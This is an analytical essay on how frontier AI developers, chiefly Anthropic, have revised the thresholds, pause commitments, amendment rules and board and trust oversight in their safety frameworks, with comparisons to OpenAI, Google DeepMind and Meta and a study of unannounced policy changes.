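Readers then asked whether two years of progress in one year meant that AI capabilities would advance twice as fast or that researchers would be twice as productive. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April, defined it in terms of capabilities. AI could now also cross the threshold by replacing the company's researchers. Anthropic would compare the pace of progress with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, instead of with the 2018–2024 average. On its updates page, Anthropic wrote that the revision did not significantly change the policy's substance, though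 it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold in the changelog.

The July wording has two conditions, and meeting either is enough. The substitution condition is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers for no more than five times what those staff cost.

The acceleration condition requires that AI capabilities as a whole be advancing, or that Anthropic expect them to advance, at least twice as fast as each of two other rates. One is the pace Anthropic would expect without significant contributions from AI. The other, which Anthropic added in July, is the fastest pace it has observed over at least three generations of models before AI contributed significantly.

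Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one year. Because progress compounds, this squares the yearly factor rather than doubling it. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a year and better algorithms contribute another factor of three, so models advance by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Two years' progress is 9 × 9 = 81, so the threshold is an advance of about 81 times in one year, compared with 18 if the yearly factor were only doubled.

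On the same figures, doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to double the pace of progress. If AI let researchers achieve two years of algorithmic gains in one, algorithms would contribute a factor of 9, while computing power would still only triple. The total would be 3 × 9 = 27, or a year and a half of ordinary progress. To reach 81, or two years of ordinary progress, with the same growth in computing power, they would need a factor of 27 from algorithms, which is three years of gains in one.

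Next, it must be plausible that automated research explains a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff, more computing power or generally higher productivity. Finally, the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster acceleration, whereas in April it was enough that it could.

Anthropic made the July change partly to settle a particular case. Suppose that without AI, progress would have slowed from ninefold a year to threefold, but AI research tools have kept it at ninefold. Two years at the slower pace would also give a ninefold gain (3 × 3), so AI has doubled the pace compared with what would have happened otherwise. This meets the April threshold but not the July one, which is based on the earlier pace and requires an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year. Anthropic decided that such a case does not count, even if AI makes progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise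 have been. It reasoned that if the slowdown from other causes kept cancelling out the help from AI, there could be a strong argument for expecting a steady trend.

This makes sense for a threshold meant to catch the start of what Anthropic calls "dramatic recursive self-improvement", where AI improves AI at an increasing rate. But a company whose progress depends that heavily on AI has already handed over much of its research, and a steady pace does not make the work easier to supervise. A separate threshold in the policy, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, covers part of that danger. The research threshold's substitution condition does not mention pace, so models able to replace every researcher should meet it even if progress is steady. Yet Anthropic phrased its ruling as applying to the whole threshold.

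The July threshold also gives less warning than the 2023 test, which was meant to trigger while a model was still safely short of the danger. Unless Anthropic forecasts the doubling correctly, the company will recognise it only after the acceleration has begun. The policy says that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible, but it contains none for automated research.

### Where OpenAI and Google DeepMind draw the line

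The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels. A model is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open up unprecedented ones. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development as well. For AI research, a model is High if it improves on how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024 as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would. It is Critical if it is a superhuman research agent, or if a generation of model improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months.

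Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, the points at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes protective measures. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework has two for AI research. A model reaches the first when its use has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates, and the second when it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at comparable cost.

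The same model could be over the threshold at one company and under it at another. OpenAI's Critical level requires progress five times as fast as in 2024, while Anthropic requires twice the pace of its comparison rates. DeepMind's acceleration level has no fixed multiple. Outsiders can use records to debate how fast progress was in 2024, but nobody can observe the progress without AI that Anthropic estimates. OpenAI also has an earlier level for research assistance, which provides roughly the kind of warning that Anthropic gave up when it removed AI R&D-4.

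### Learning, or a trigger that moves?

The redrafting could reflect honest learning about something difficult to measure. Anthropic published the changes and gave technical reasons for many of them, several of which are convincing. The 2023 text did say little about societal risk, and the February 2026 wording was ambiguous. Not every change made the policy more permissive. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to require potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19, and since May 2026 comparable damage has been enough. The same redraft made the threshold harder to meet in another respect, because the model must now substitute for one of a few hundred leading specialists, whereas significant help to an expert team used to be enough. Most importantly, Anthropic determined in November 2026 that it had met its research threshold, so that threshold could still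 be met after the changes.

The timing supports a less charitable reading. Anthropic removed AI R&D-4 two weeks after admitting that it was struggling to rule that threshold out. The July redraft also made the acceleration condition harder to meet, since it excludes some cases that the April version covered and adds none. Anthropic attributed the change to issues that "have come up in discussion", but did not say whether its own research then resembled the excluded case, in which AI keeps a steady pace from slowing. If it did, Anthropic changed a trigger it was close to meeting, but if the case was hypothetical, the company closed a gap in the definition before it mattered.

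The learning explanation seems to account for most of the history, especially the move away from the replication tasks. It explains what happened in February less well, because Anthropic could have kept the early threshold and admitted that it was uncertain. Both explanations can be true, since a company learns most about a threshold as it approaches it, which is also when looser wording helps the company most. An outsider who sees only the drafts cannot tell the two apart. Applying a narrower definition only to models that the company has not yet begun to test would be a partial remedy.

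### The price of declaring a crossing

Suppose a company is honest but must act on uncertain evidence. Let q be the chance, in its own view, that a model has crossed the threshold. Let H be the harm that a declaration would prevent if the model has crossed, and D the cost of declaring. The company should declare when

qH > D

or in other words when q is greater than D/H. The numbers here are invented. If H is 1,000 and D is 50, the company declares once it thinks there is more than a 5 per cent chance of a crossing. If D rises to 600, it waits until the chance is above 60 per cent. Nobody has lied, but the expensive consequence has turned "act unless you can rule it out" into "act when you are fairly sure". Wishful thinking would raise the bar further.

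This fits the pressure Karnofsky described inside Anthropic. AI R&D-4 was easy to act on because the required security was already in place and the company had written its sabotage reports before concluding that a model had crossed the threshold. AI R&D-5 would have required protection against state-backed thieves, a requirement he feared could force a pause, so the company had a strong reason to conclude that there was too little evidence of a crossing.

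A company can remove this perverse incentive by attaching a smaller consequence to crossing a threshold. Anthropic did this in its February rewrite by dropping the unilateral pledge to pause, and the determination in November is consistent with a company reporting a crossing more readily when the consequence is smaller. But the company is then promising less. A promise with a severe consequence is reliable only if someone who would not bear that consequence helps judge whether the threshold has been crossed.

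An outside reviewer would not lose revenue if a model were declared to have crossed the threshold, and so may raise too many false alarms. Getting both the company's judgment and the reviewer's is still useful, since with opposite incentives they are unlikely to make the same mistake.

### Which parts could an outsider check?

The July wording combines things a reviewer could measure with things that nobody can.

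| Part of the judgment | Evidence a reviewer would need | How far it could settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Models could replace all research staff | Trials on real research projects | Partly, as trials cover only a sample of the work |
| The cost is within a factor of five | Payroll and computing bills | Mostly |
| The present pace of progress | Test scores for released and internal models | Mostly, if both sides agree on the tests |
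| The fastest past pace | Records of at least three model generations | Mostly, if both sides agree which generations had little help from AI |
| The pace expected without AI | Estimates and their assumptions | Only whether the estimate is reasonable |
| Automation explains much of the doubling | Staff numbers, computing budgets and logs of AI use | Partly |
| Further acceleration is likely | Dated forecasts | Only in hindsight |

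The estimate of progress without AI is the hardest to check, and it leaves the company the most freedom. A reviewer could still rerun the calculation with other assumptions and publish the range of answers. The uncertainty matters little if every reasonable assumption leads to the same verdict. But if a small adjustment changes the verdict, as it would have with the informal factor of three in 2024, readers would learn that the result depends on the company's judgment.

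A reviewer would also need to see the actual criteria. For biological and other weapons, Anthropic kept a list in 2025 of the specific capabilities that would lead to stronger protections. It treated the list as sensitive and planned to share it with government AI safety institutes and an industry body. This secrecy is justified because the list could help an attacker, but it leaves the public with only a general description of the threshold.

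In 2023, Anthropic guessed that the level after ASL-3, which would include autonomous AI research, would need external audits to verify its protections. Its 2026 policy requires external review when Anthropic declares that a model has crossed the threshold. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that a model is below the threshold, no outsider has to examine that conclusion unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review.

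## Can a company take the promise back?

Anthropic redefined its thresholds several times but kept its promise to stop if its safeguards were not ready. On 24 February 2026, it withdrew that promise by rewriting the policy, which its own rules allowed. The withdrawal was not a breach, because the company had not yet had to choose between pausing and going ahead without the required protections.

### What Anthropic had promised

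Under the first version of the policy, Anthropic had to stop training or hold back a release whenever it could not supply the safeguards its models required. Version 2.0 softened this wording in October 2024. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of companies' safety frameworks and found that the new version replaced the general pause with a duty to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". If a model needed ASL-3 protections that were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that were faster or simpler to implement, as long as they gave the same level of assurance.

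Zhu reasonably counts this as a weakened promise, but the pause had not disappeared. In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic promised to compare each model in training with the model that had first required ASL-3 security. If the new model was at least as capable, Anthropic would stop training until the security was in place and it had established that the security was sufficient. The changelog entries for versions 2.1 and 2.2 do not mention a new pause, so version 2.0 probably contained this one too. The 2024 rewrite therefore seems to have narrowed the pause. Anthropic could try substitutes first, and its executives judged whether they were adequate.

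Anthropic continued to describe the policy in absolute terms, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opens by calling the policy "a public commitment".

### How the escape clause grew

The policy had an escape clause from the beginning, which let the company relax its commitment in stated circumstances. The 2023 version covered only extreme emergencies. GovAI quotes its example of a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent.

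The second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. If Anthropic did so, it would put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

Suppose Anthropic has a new model that can help a novice make a biological weapon, and the model's filters are not ready. A rival has just released a similar model with weak filters. Under the 2023 clause, Anthropic would have to wait, because the rival's release is not an imminent global catastrophe. Under the 2024 clause, one such rival would be enough for Anthropic to release its model, and Anthropic itself would judge whether the rival's protections were equivalent.

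Anthropic put the clause in a footnote. Its changelog entry for version 2.0, as Anthropic reprinted it in 2026, lists the changes the company considered most notable but does not mention the clause. GovAI points out that the clause made all of the policy's commitments conditional in principle. Few readers seem to have understood them that way, and Karnofsky later accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing unilaterally.

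Other companies added similar exceptions. In April 2025, according to Zhu, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a High or Critical system without comparable ones, and listed the change in its changelog. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework lets the company consider its competitors' risks when deciding whether to deploy a model. If several companies near the frontier have such clauses, the first to go ahead without safeguards can free the others from their promises.

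### What Anthropic removed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the pause in training and a promise to delete a model's weights in some circumstances. Anthropic also stopped describing the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It replaced these with two lists. The first covers what Anthropic would do regardless of what its rivals did, and the second gives recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic would not commit to following alone.

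The difference is largest at the threshold for automated research. Anthropic recommends that any developer reaching it make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. The developer should also argue that malicious employees could not do so and that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. This would probably require security at about Level 4 on the research organisation RAND's scale, a level meant to stop state-backed thieves.

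Anthropic promised that it would itself pursue ambitious security research, keep central logs of all critical development work, systematically test its models' behaviour and publish reports on the results. It could do all of this and still have an unsafe model. Much of the list therefore resembles a promise to have experts attack the safeguards, which Anthropic had distinguished in 2023 from its own promise that the safeguards would withstand such attacks.

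Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place, as GovAI stresses. The company promised to maintain at least ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. But GovAI found it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not meet even these remaining commitments.

GovAI also noted that the starting point changed. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if its competitors had weaker ones. Under the new policy, it starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if its competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The two approaches could lead to similar results if Anthropic had perfect information about its competitors. But rival companies normally have poor information about each other, so the outcome depends largely on the starting point.

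### The collective action argument

Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which parties acting alone cannot achieve what they could achieve together. The danger to the world depends on every leading developer. Anthropic argued that if one stopped to build safeguards while the others continued without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company said this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

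A simple model shows when this argument works. The numbers are invented. Suppose the risk of catastrophe depends on which company first builds a very powerful system. It is 6 per cent if Anthropic does so, and 10 per cent if a less careful rival does. If Anthropic continues, it has an even chance of being first, so the overall risk is

0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 10 = 8 per cent.

If Anthropic pauses alone, a rival will be first and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent instead of 6. The pause makes the world more dangerous, even though a 6 per cent risk from Anthropic's own system would be far too high by almost any standard.

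Now suppose the pause might persuade governments or rivals to stop too, which would bring the risk down to 1 per cent. If the chance of this is s, the risk after a pause is

s × 1 + (1 − s) × 10 = 10 − 9s.

This is below 8 when s is greater than 2/9, or about 22 per cent. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether anyone would follow. GovAI thinks a pause would have credibly signalled that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted others to deal with the collective action problem.

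Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thinks s is small now. He believes some companies not far behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity. He also expects a long period in which a developer can neither show that its models are safe nor convince anyone else that they are dangerous. Anthropic's experience assessing the risk from biological weapons supports this. Nine months after the company switched on its ASL-3 protections as a precaution, he said it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-funded randomised trial and other efforts. A company that paused during such a period might look alarmist, and its warnings could carry less weight later. Karnofsky also thinks a call for everyone to slow down is more credible from a company near the front of a race than from one that has dropped out.

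The model leaves out the possibility that Anthropic makes its rivals less careful by competing with them. If a rival's risk is 14 per cent when it has to race Anthropic and 10 per cent when it does not, the risk from continuing is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 14 = 10 per cent, the same as from pausing. Anthropic does not consider this effect in the policy's explanation. The argument also assumes that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals. That may well be true, but any developer can believe the same about itself, and none will pause if they all do.

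### A promise that nobody expects to be kept

Karnofsky's other main reason was that the old promise pressured the company to find that no model had crossed a higher threshold. This would be a good reason to withdraw a promise even if the promise had no effect on competitors. If a company is never going to pause, its promise doesn't prevent any danger and gives the company a reason to understate the danger.

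Karnofsky also objected to rigid commitments more generally. A firm commitment helps prevent bad decisions if the company has foreseen the future correctly, but otherwise it makes the right decision harder. Employees who think a requirement is unreasonable may follow its wording while ignoring its purpose, and come to resent safety rules in general. Karnofsky thought a company could be right to pause alone in some future circumstances, but he had little confidence that he could define them well enough for a commitment.

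Anthropic could have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came. Karnofsky didn't think this would have been obviously wrong. But he feared staff would have had to work from two incompatible plans, one listing achievable goals and the other whatever would make the risk very low. He also thought dropping the promise at the last moment would encourage other companies to drop their own promises as soon as keeping them became inconvenient.

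Withdrawing a promise early has a drawback, though. A company that invokes an escape clause has to explain why it is proceeding with a particular model without the safeguards it once thought necessary. Anthropic withdrew its promise before any such model existed, so it could discuss the question in general terms. It has since had to assess its models in Risk Reports, but no broken or suspended promise draws attention to those assessments.

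Karnofsky did not believe a policy like this would make any leading company pause for long on its own, so he thought little was lost by admitting this. He may be right, but Anthropic is one of those companies, so his forecast about it is hard to separate from the decision he was helping it make.

### What remains of the pause

Anthropic still has two promises to delay in an appendix about competitors. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, which since July 2026 has meant models that cross the threshold for automated research. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but could not automate research would not trigger either promise.

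The first promise applies if Anthropic has such a model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument. The promise ends when the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic will then delay until, as far as it can tell, its overall level of protection matches or exceeds theirs.

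The appendix also covers what Anthropic calls "general upleveling". If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but it does not promise any delay.

| What Anthropic believes about its competitors | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model | Yes, while its lead lasts |
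| Strong evidence that all with such models can show strong safety | Yes, until it matches them |
| One has a better safeguard at similar cost | No, but it will try to match it |
| At least one is close behind with weak safeguards | No |
| Too little evidence to tell | No |

Anthropic said the situation in the fourth row was likely enough to justify the rewrite. So the company has promised to delay when it is well ahead or its rivals are careful, which is when delay would hurt it least. This follows from the collective action argument, because in those cases delay is also least likely to put a reckless developer in the lead. But the company has made no promise to delay when competition is fiercest.

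Anthropic has since tried to soften this impression. In April 2026, it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate, even if the policy did not require it. By July, it had also written in the appendix that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the listed promises don't cover. This is a useful statement of intent that employees could quote in an argument with management. But a company is always free to pause its own work, and it can strongly consider pausing and still decide not to.

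### Who could check the conditions?

Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these scenarios applies and will have to use its best judgment. It would need to know what its competitors' unreleased models can do, how soon their next models will arrive, and how well their safeguards work. Competitors have good commercial reasons to keep this secret.

An outsider would find this even harder. A reviewer who reads Anthropic's Risk Report can check whether the company's reasoning about its rivals makes sense, but not whether those rivals have a stronger model they haven't released. The most plausible checker is a body with access to several developers, such as a government institute that tests their models before release. It could tell whether one company was far ahead if the others gave it access to their internal models, but it would also need to be free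 to share its conclusion.

The wording makes a false claim hard to expose because both promises depend on what evidence Anthropic has, as well as on the facts. If every rival had strong safeguards but two had published very little about them, Anthropic could honestly say that it lacked strong evidence, and it would have no duty to delay. Finding out more would not make the company any freer to proceed. Requiring Anthropic to ask competitors for the evidence and publish whether they supplied it would reduce this problem.

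The second promise would also be slow to take effect if every company copied it. Suppose two companies each promise to match the other's safety once the other can show that it is strong. Until one of them does this hard work voluntarily, neither has to delay. A third company with weak safeguards would also release both from their promises. Anthropic responds that developers should make their safety work visible to others, as it intends to do. If they all did, the promise could help prevent a race to the bottom, but the rest of the policy assumes that developers won't cooperate in this way.

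### Replies to the withdrawal

When Anthropic withdrew the promise, it lost trust among people who had read it as binding. GovAI blames the company for some of this loss, because it gave the impression that the commitment was binding and did not correct it. Someone who believed the first promise and saw Anthropic withdraw it before it was tested also has less reason to rely on the promises in the new policy's appendix, which Anthropic can withdraw in the same way.

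Karnofsky regretted that people treated the old policy as untouchable. He wanted them to judge each revision by whether it improved the policy, without a strong presumption against loosening it. That is a sensible way to judge an ordinary plan, but a promise is meant to give other people a reason to expect something even after the promiser changes its mind. If a change of mind is enough to justify withdrawing the promise, the company has only told outsiders what it currently expects to do.

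GovAI was also concerned that other companies would follow Anthropic. By its count, 11 others had adopted similar frameworks, many modelled on Anthropic's. These companies could cite Anthropic's reasoning to weaken their own pauses without adding the reports and public goals that Anthropic introduced at the same time. In April 2026, according to Zhu, Meta changed its response to a model above its "high" risk threshold from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Under the new rule, Meta needs strong evidence that the mitigations reduce the risk to a moderate level or lower. Nothing in the record shows that Meta was following Anthropic, though the timing fits GovAI's concern. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made their own promises more flexible before Anthropic withdrew its pause.

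GovAI nevertheless came to see the rewrite more favourably than it had at first. It compared three options:

- Anthropic could keep the promise and actually pause. It would then fall behind its competitors and, in its own view, lose its ability to do safety research.
- It could keep the promise and invoke the escape clause when necessary. This would give it an incentive to argue that it was adding little to the overall risk, even if that was untrue.
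- It could drop the promise, explain why, and add other measures.

GovAI preferred the third because it thought being honest about real constraints was better than making a commitment Anthropic would not follow. It had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so it believed that less was lost by removing the promise than critics feared. It still expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because doing so no longer meant publicly breaking a well-known promise.

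The comparison is reasonable, but the third option keeps part of the second's bad incentive. Anthropic may still justify going ahead by pointing to the risks that rivals already pose, and it still writes that assessment itself. All the options also leave the decision with Anthropic. It could have kept the promise and let an independent body decide whether a rival's conduct justified using the escape clause. Anthropic could then still have proceeded if a reckless competitor really did, but it would have been harder for it to exaggerate the problem. Finding a body that was competent, well informed and acceptable to the company would have been difficult.

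GovAI suggested smaller promises that Anthropic could have kept regardless of competition, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. It also argued that if a company believes only collective action can solve the problem, it should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has done some advocacy, but GovAI thought this was less than Anthropic's own reasoning required.

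### Changes that companies did not announce

Anthropic openly withdrew its promise to pause and explained the decision at length. People were able to dispute the decision because they knew what had changed. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, asked how often companies are this clear about changes to their safety frameworks.

Zhu collected every public framework version he could retrieve from the 12 developers that had published one, and traced 710 commitments through 12 pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers. He counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firm the obligation was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. He then compared each material change with the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or announcement.

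The companies had published an account for eight of the pairs, which contained 392 material changes. For 140 of these, a reader of the account could learn what had changed and in which direction. For another 134, the account gave only the general area of the change. Microsoft, for example, said it was "adjusting" how often it reviewed its framework, but not that the interval was going from six months to twelve. The accounts did not mention the other 118 changes. Counting only those 118 as silent gives a rate of 30 per cent, and adding the vague cases raises it to 64 per cent. These rates exclude xAI's four revisions, for which it published no account.

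Of 306 changes to existing commitments across all 12 pairs, 230 (75 per cent) loosened them, by weakening or removing a commitment or moving it out of the framework. On the strict definition, 70 per cent of these loosenings were silent, compared with 52 per cent of the changes that strengthened a commitment. On the lenient definition, the figures were 33 and 30 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. The companies therefore seem to have been vaguer about loosening commitments than about strengthening them, but were not clearly more likely to leave loosenings out altogether.

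These figures depend on many small judgments. A Claude model did the first round of coding, and Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 rows individually. He ran the coding again three times and re-examined all 249 rows where any of those runs disagreed with his codes. He then had fresh copies of the model code the disputed rows without seeing his answers, and settled the remaining differences himself. Through this process, the strict rate stayed almost unchanged, going from 67 to 64 per cent. The lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 per cent, because many changes that had first looked silent turned out to be vaguely mentioned somewhere.

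Two other Claude models then coded a sample. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material, but their agreement on how clearly the company had announced a change fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Zhu was the only human coder, and he had designed the rules and held the hypothesis. Anthropic, one of the companies under study, made all the AI coders. The finding that companies often leave readers to discover changes for themselves seems secure, but the exact percentages are less certain.

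The individual cases are easier to check, because Zhu prints the old and new wording of each one. OpenAI dropped a commitment to keep enabling external research and government access for model releases, leaving only an optional provision for third-party evaluation. It did not list this change in its 12-item changelog. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research had included the example of a twofold acceleration relative to 2020–2024. The company removed that example and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Meta replaced a file without changing its version number, and the new copy no longer covered models that only match the most capable existing ones.

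Anthropic's February rewrite contained 86 material changes. Even on the lenient definition, the company's account of the rewrite did not identify 27 of them. It did not mention that Anthropic had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, or that commitments to audit the company's security now had only a looser counterpart in a separate compliance document. So a company can be candid about the most controversial change in a revision and still leave readers unaware of many others.

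Zhu does not infer any intention to hide these changes. An organisation may describe a revision by its main themes and overlook the details. Either way, an outside reviewer who checks the company only against its current policy will miss every earlier loosening.

He proposes that companies list every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy largely achieves this by showing every edit, although readers still have to work out which edits matter. Anthropic has published such copies for five revisions, but not for the one that removed the pause. Zhu found that the marked-up copy of its April 2026 revision showed all five material changes, but the accompanying summaries did not clearly describe two of them.

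### Who may change the promise, and how quickly?

A company's amendment rule determines whether it can escape its promise, since even a perfect list of changes would only show outsiders what they had lost. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new version on or before the date it takes effect, but it does not have to give advance notice. Anthropic announced version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, the same day it came into force, so outsiders had no chance to object while the old promise still applied.

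Karnofsky had been pressing for the rewrite for about a year, however, and because it took so much work, he disputes the idea that the company can revise its policy whenever it likes. The delay mattered because the old text stayed in force that year, and Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections under it. Still, the obstacles were internal, and people who wanted to loosen the policy were in a position to overcome them.

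In the earlier model, a company would rather pause than break its promise if pL + v is greater than C, what the company would lose by pausing. Let A be what it would lose by amending the promise openly, including the internal work, the criticism and the lost trust. If the company can also amend the promise, it pauses only if C is smaller than both pL + v and A.

Suppose outside review has raised the cost of breaking the promise, pL + v, to 150, and pausing costs 100. The company will not break its promise. But if openly amending the promise costs only 60, it will do that instead and keep developing. Better review of compliance would then not make the company pause, because it would already be complying with the amended promise.

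A notice period raises the cost of amending the policy. Suppose the pause would last ten months and cost 10 a month, and the amendment itself would cost 60. If the company must give six months' notice before loosening its policy, it has to pause for those six months, which costs another 60. Amending would then cost 120 in total, so the company would do better to complete the pause for 100. With one month's notice, amending would cost only 70, so the company would amend.

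If a company needs someone else's consent to take back its promise, it cannot simply pay to overcome a refusal. The promise is then as firm as the person or body whose consent is needed. A requirement only to consult them would not give them the power to refuse.

A promise that a company can change with immediate effect can still influence its behaviour, but mainly when keeping the promise is easier than facing the embarrassment of changing it. If the company must give six months' notice of a change, the promise can bind it for those six months. Had such a rule applied in February 2026, Anthropic's old commitment would have stayed in force until 24 August, and a model that met its conditions before then would have tested whether Anthropic kept it.

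Notice also has drawbacks. A company might discover that its policy was harmful and still have to follow it for months, or a reckless rival might move ahead during the delay. The company could limit the damage by applying the delay only to changes that loosen the policy, with an exception for emergencies. Someone would then have to decide whether there was an emergency, and under Anthropic's present arrangements that would most naturally be its board.

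## What can boards and trusts refuse?

A company's board, or a trust with power over it, could in principle hold the company to a promise to pause without outside help. How well it can do so depends on four things. Its members need to be independent of the managers they check, which is doubtful if those managers chose them or can remove them. They need evidence that management has not selected for them. They need the power to refuse a particular decision, such as a release. Finally, it matters whether a release must wait for their approval, even when they are busy or undecided, or goes ahead unless they object in time.

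### Who decides at Anthropic

At Anthropic, staff draft each Risk Report, collect criticism from colleagues, and send both to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the final decision. Version 3.4 of the policy then requires them to share the decision, the report and the criticism "promptly" with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The decision does not normally need either body's approval. The board could still overrule the chief executive, as company boards generally can, but the policy does not require it to consider the decision before a release.

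*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's policy before the February 2026 rewrite. Under that policy, the Trust received deployment decisions and the supporting reports before Anthropic went ahead. The trustees had no veto, but they could object while there was still time to change the decision. The current policy does not guarantee them this advance notice.

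The one exception is when marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to proceed. The board and the Trust must then both approve the Risk Report, so either can block it by doing nothing. But the executives largely control whether the exception applies. They would need both approvals if they argued that a model is dangerous but adds little to the danger from rivals' models, and neither if they concluded that its safeguards keep the risk low. An honest admission of high risk therefore gets more scrutiny than a mistaken claim of safety. The Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people who make the decision, is also responsible for interpreting the policy in borderline cases, and so helps decide whether the decision must go to the board.

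The approval requirement also applies to reports rather than models. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months and can release models in between. If a new public model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, the company publishes a separate analysis, but the policy doesn't require the board or the Trust to approve that analysis. GovAI's suggestion that the board approve every model above a set capability would close both gaps, because the requirement would apply however the executives justified a release and whenever they made it.

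Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for the choice of reviewers. The Trust can also declare on its own that a published report omits too much, which makes a review compulsory if the model has crossed the automated research threshold. The trustees can therefore get an assessment that management did not write, although the review they request may be kept private.

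The trustees also have to know when to ask. Most of what they know comes from Anthropic's reports and briefings, so they may never suspect a problem that the company has missed or played down. Employees could be a second source, since at least 200 of them see the unredacted Risk Report and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets quarterly updates on such complaints, but the policy does not require the company to send them to the Trust.

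### What the trustees can do to the board

The Trust's main power is to elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors, through a special class of stock called Class T. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that the Trust could at first elect one director out of five, rising in stages to three. Anthropic picked the first five trustees in 2023, and under the rules it announced then, the trustees elect their own successors for one-year terms. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements meant to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company.

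In TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, an Anthropic spokesperson said that the Trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee, even when it could choose most of the directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found no power to remove them in the company's 2026 prospectus either. To stop a release, trustees would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the directors would then have to overrule the chief executive. This would probably take too long if the release were a few days away. The power to choose directors is more useful in advance, for putting cautious people on the board.

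Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock market listing on 26 October 2026. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carried a Reuters report, the Trust will elect a majority of the board. A separate entity, Founder LLC, will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on other shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the seven co-founders decide by majority how to cast those votes. Any four of them can therefore control the outcome.

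The Trust's majority may be weaker than it sounds. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes a board of seven. The Trust elects three directors, and the other shareholders, with the founders in the majority, elect three more. The Trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. If this is right, the Trust can fill only three seats by itself. To outvote the founders' side, it needs the seventh director's vote, and that side can probably block the director's appointment or removal.

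The detail about the seventh seat is less certain than the rest, because HeadTopics compiled its account partly by machine from another outlet's story and rounds the founders' vote to 51 per cent. But the detail fits what Reuters found about the committee. Nasdaq's rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the Trust elects most of the board, and a controlled company does not need an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. The Trust's power over the board therefore allowed a founder to help decide who fills one of the Trust's seats.

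In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. The original design also let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but he considers it a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety.

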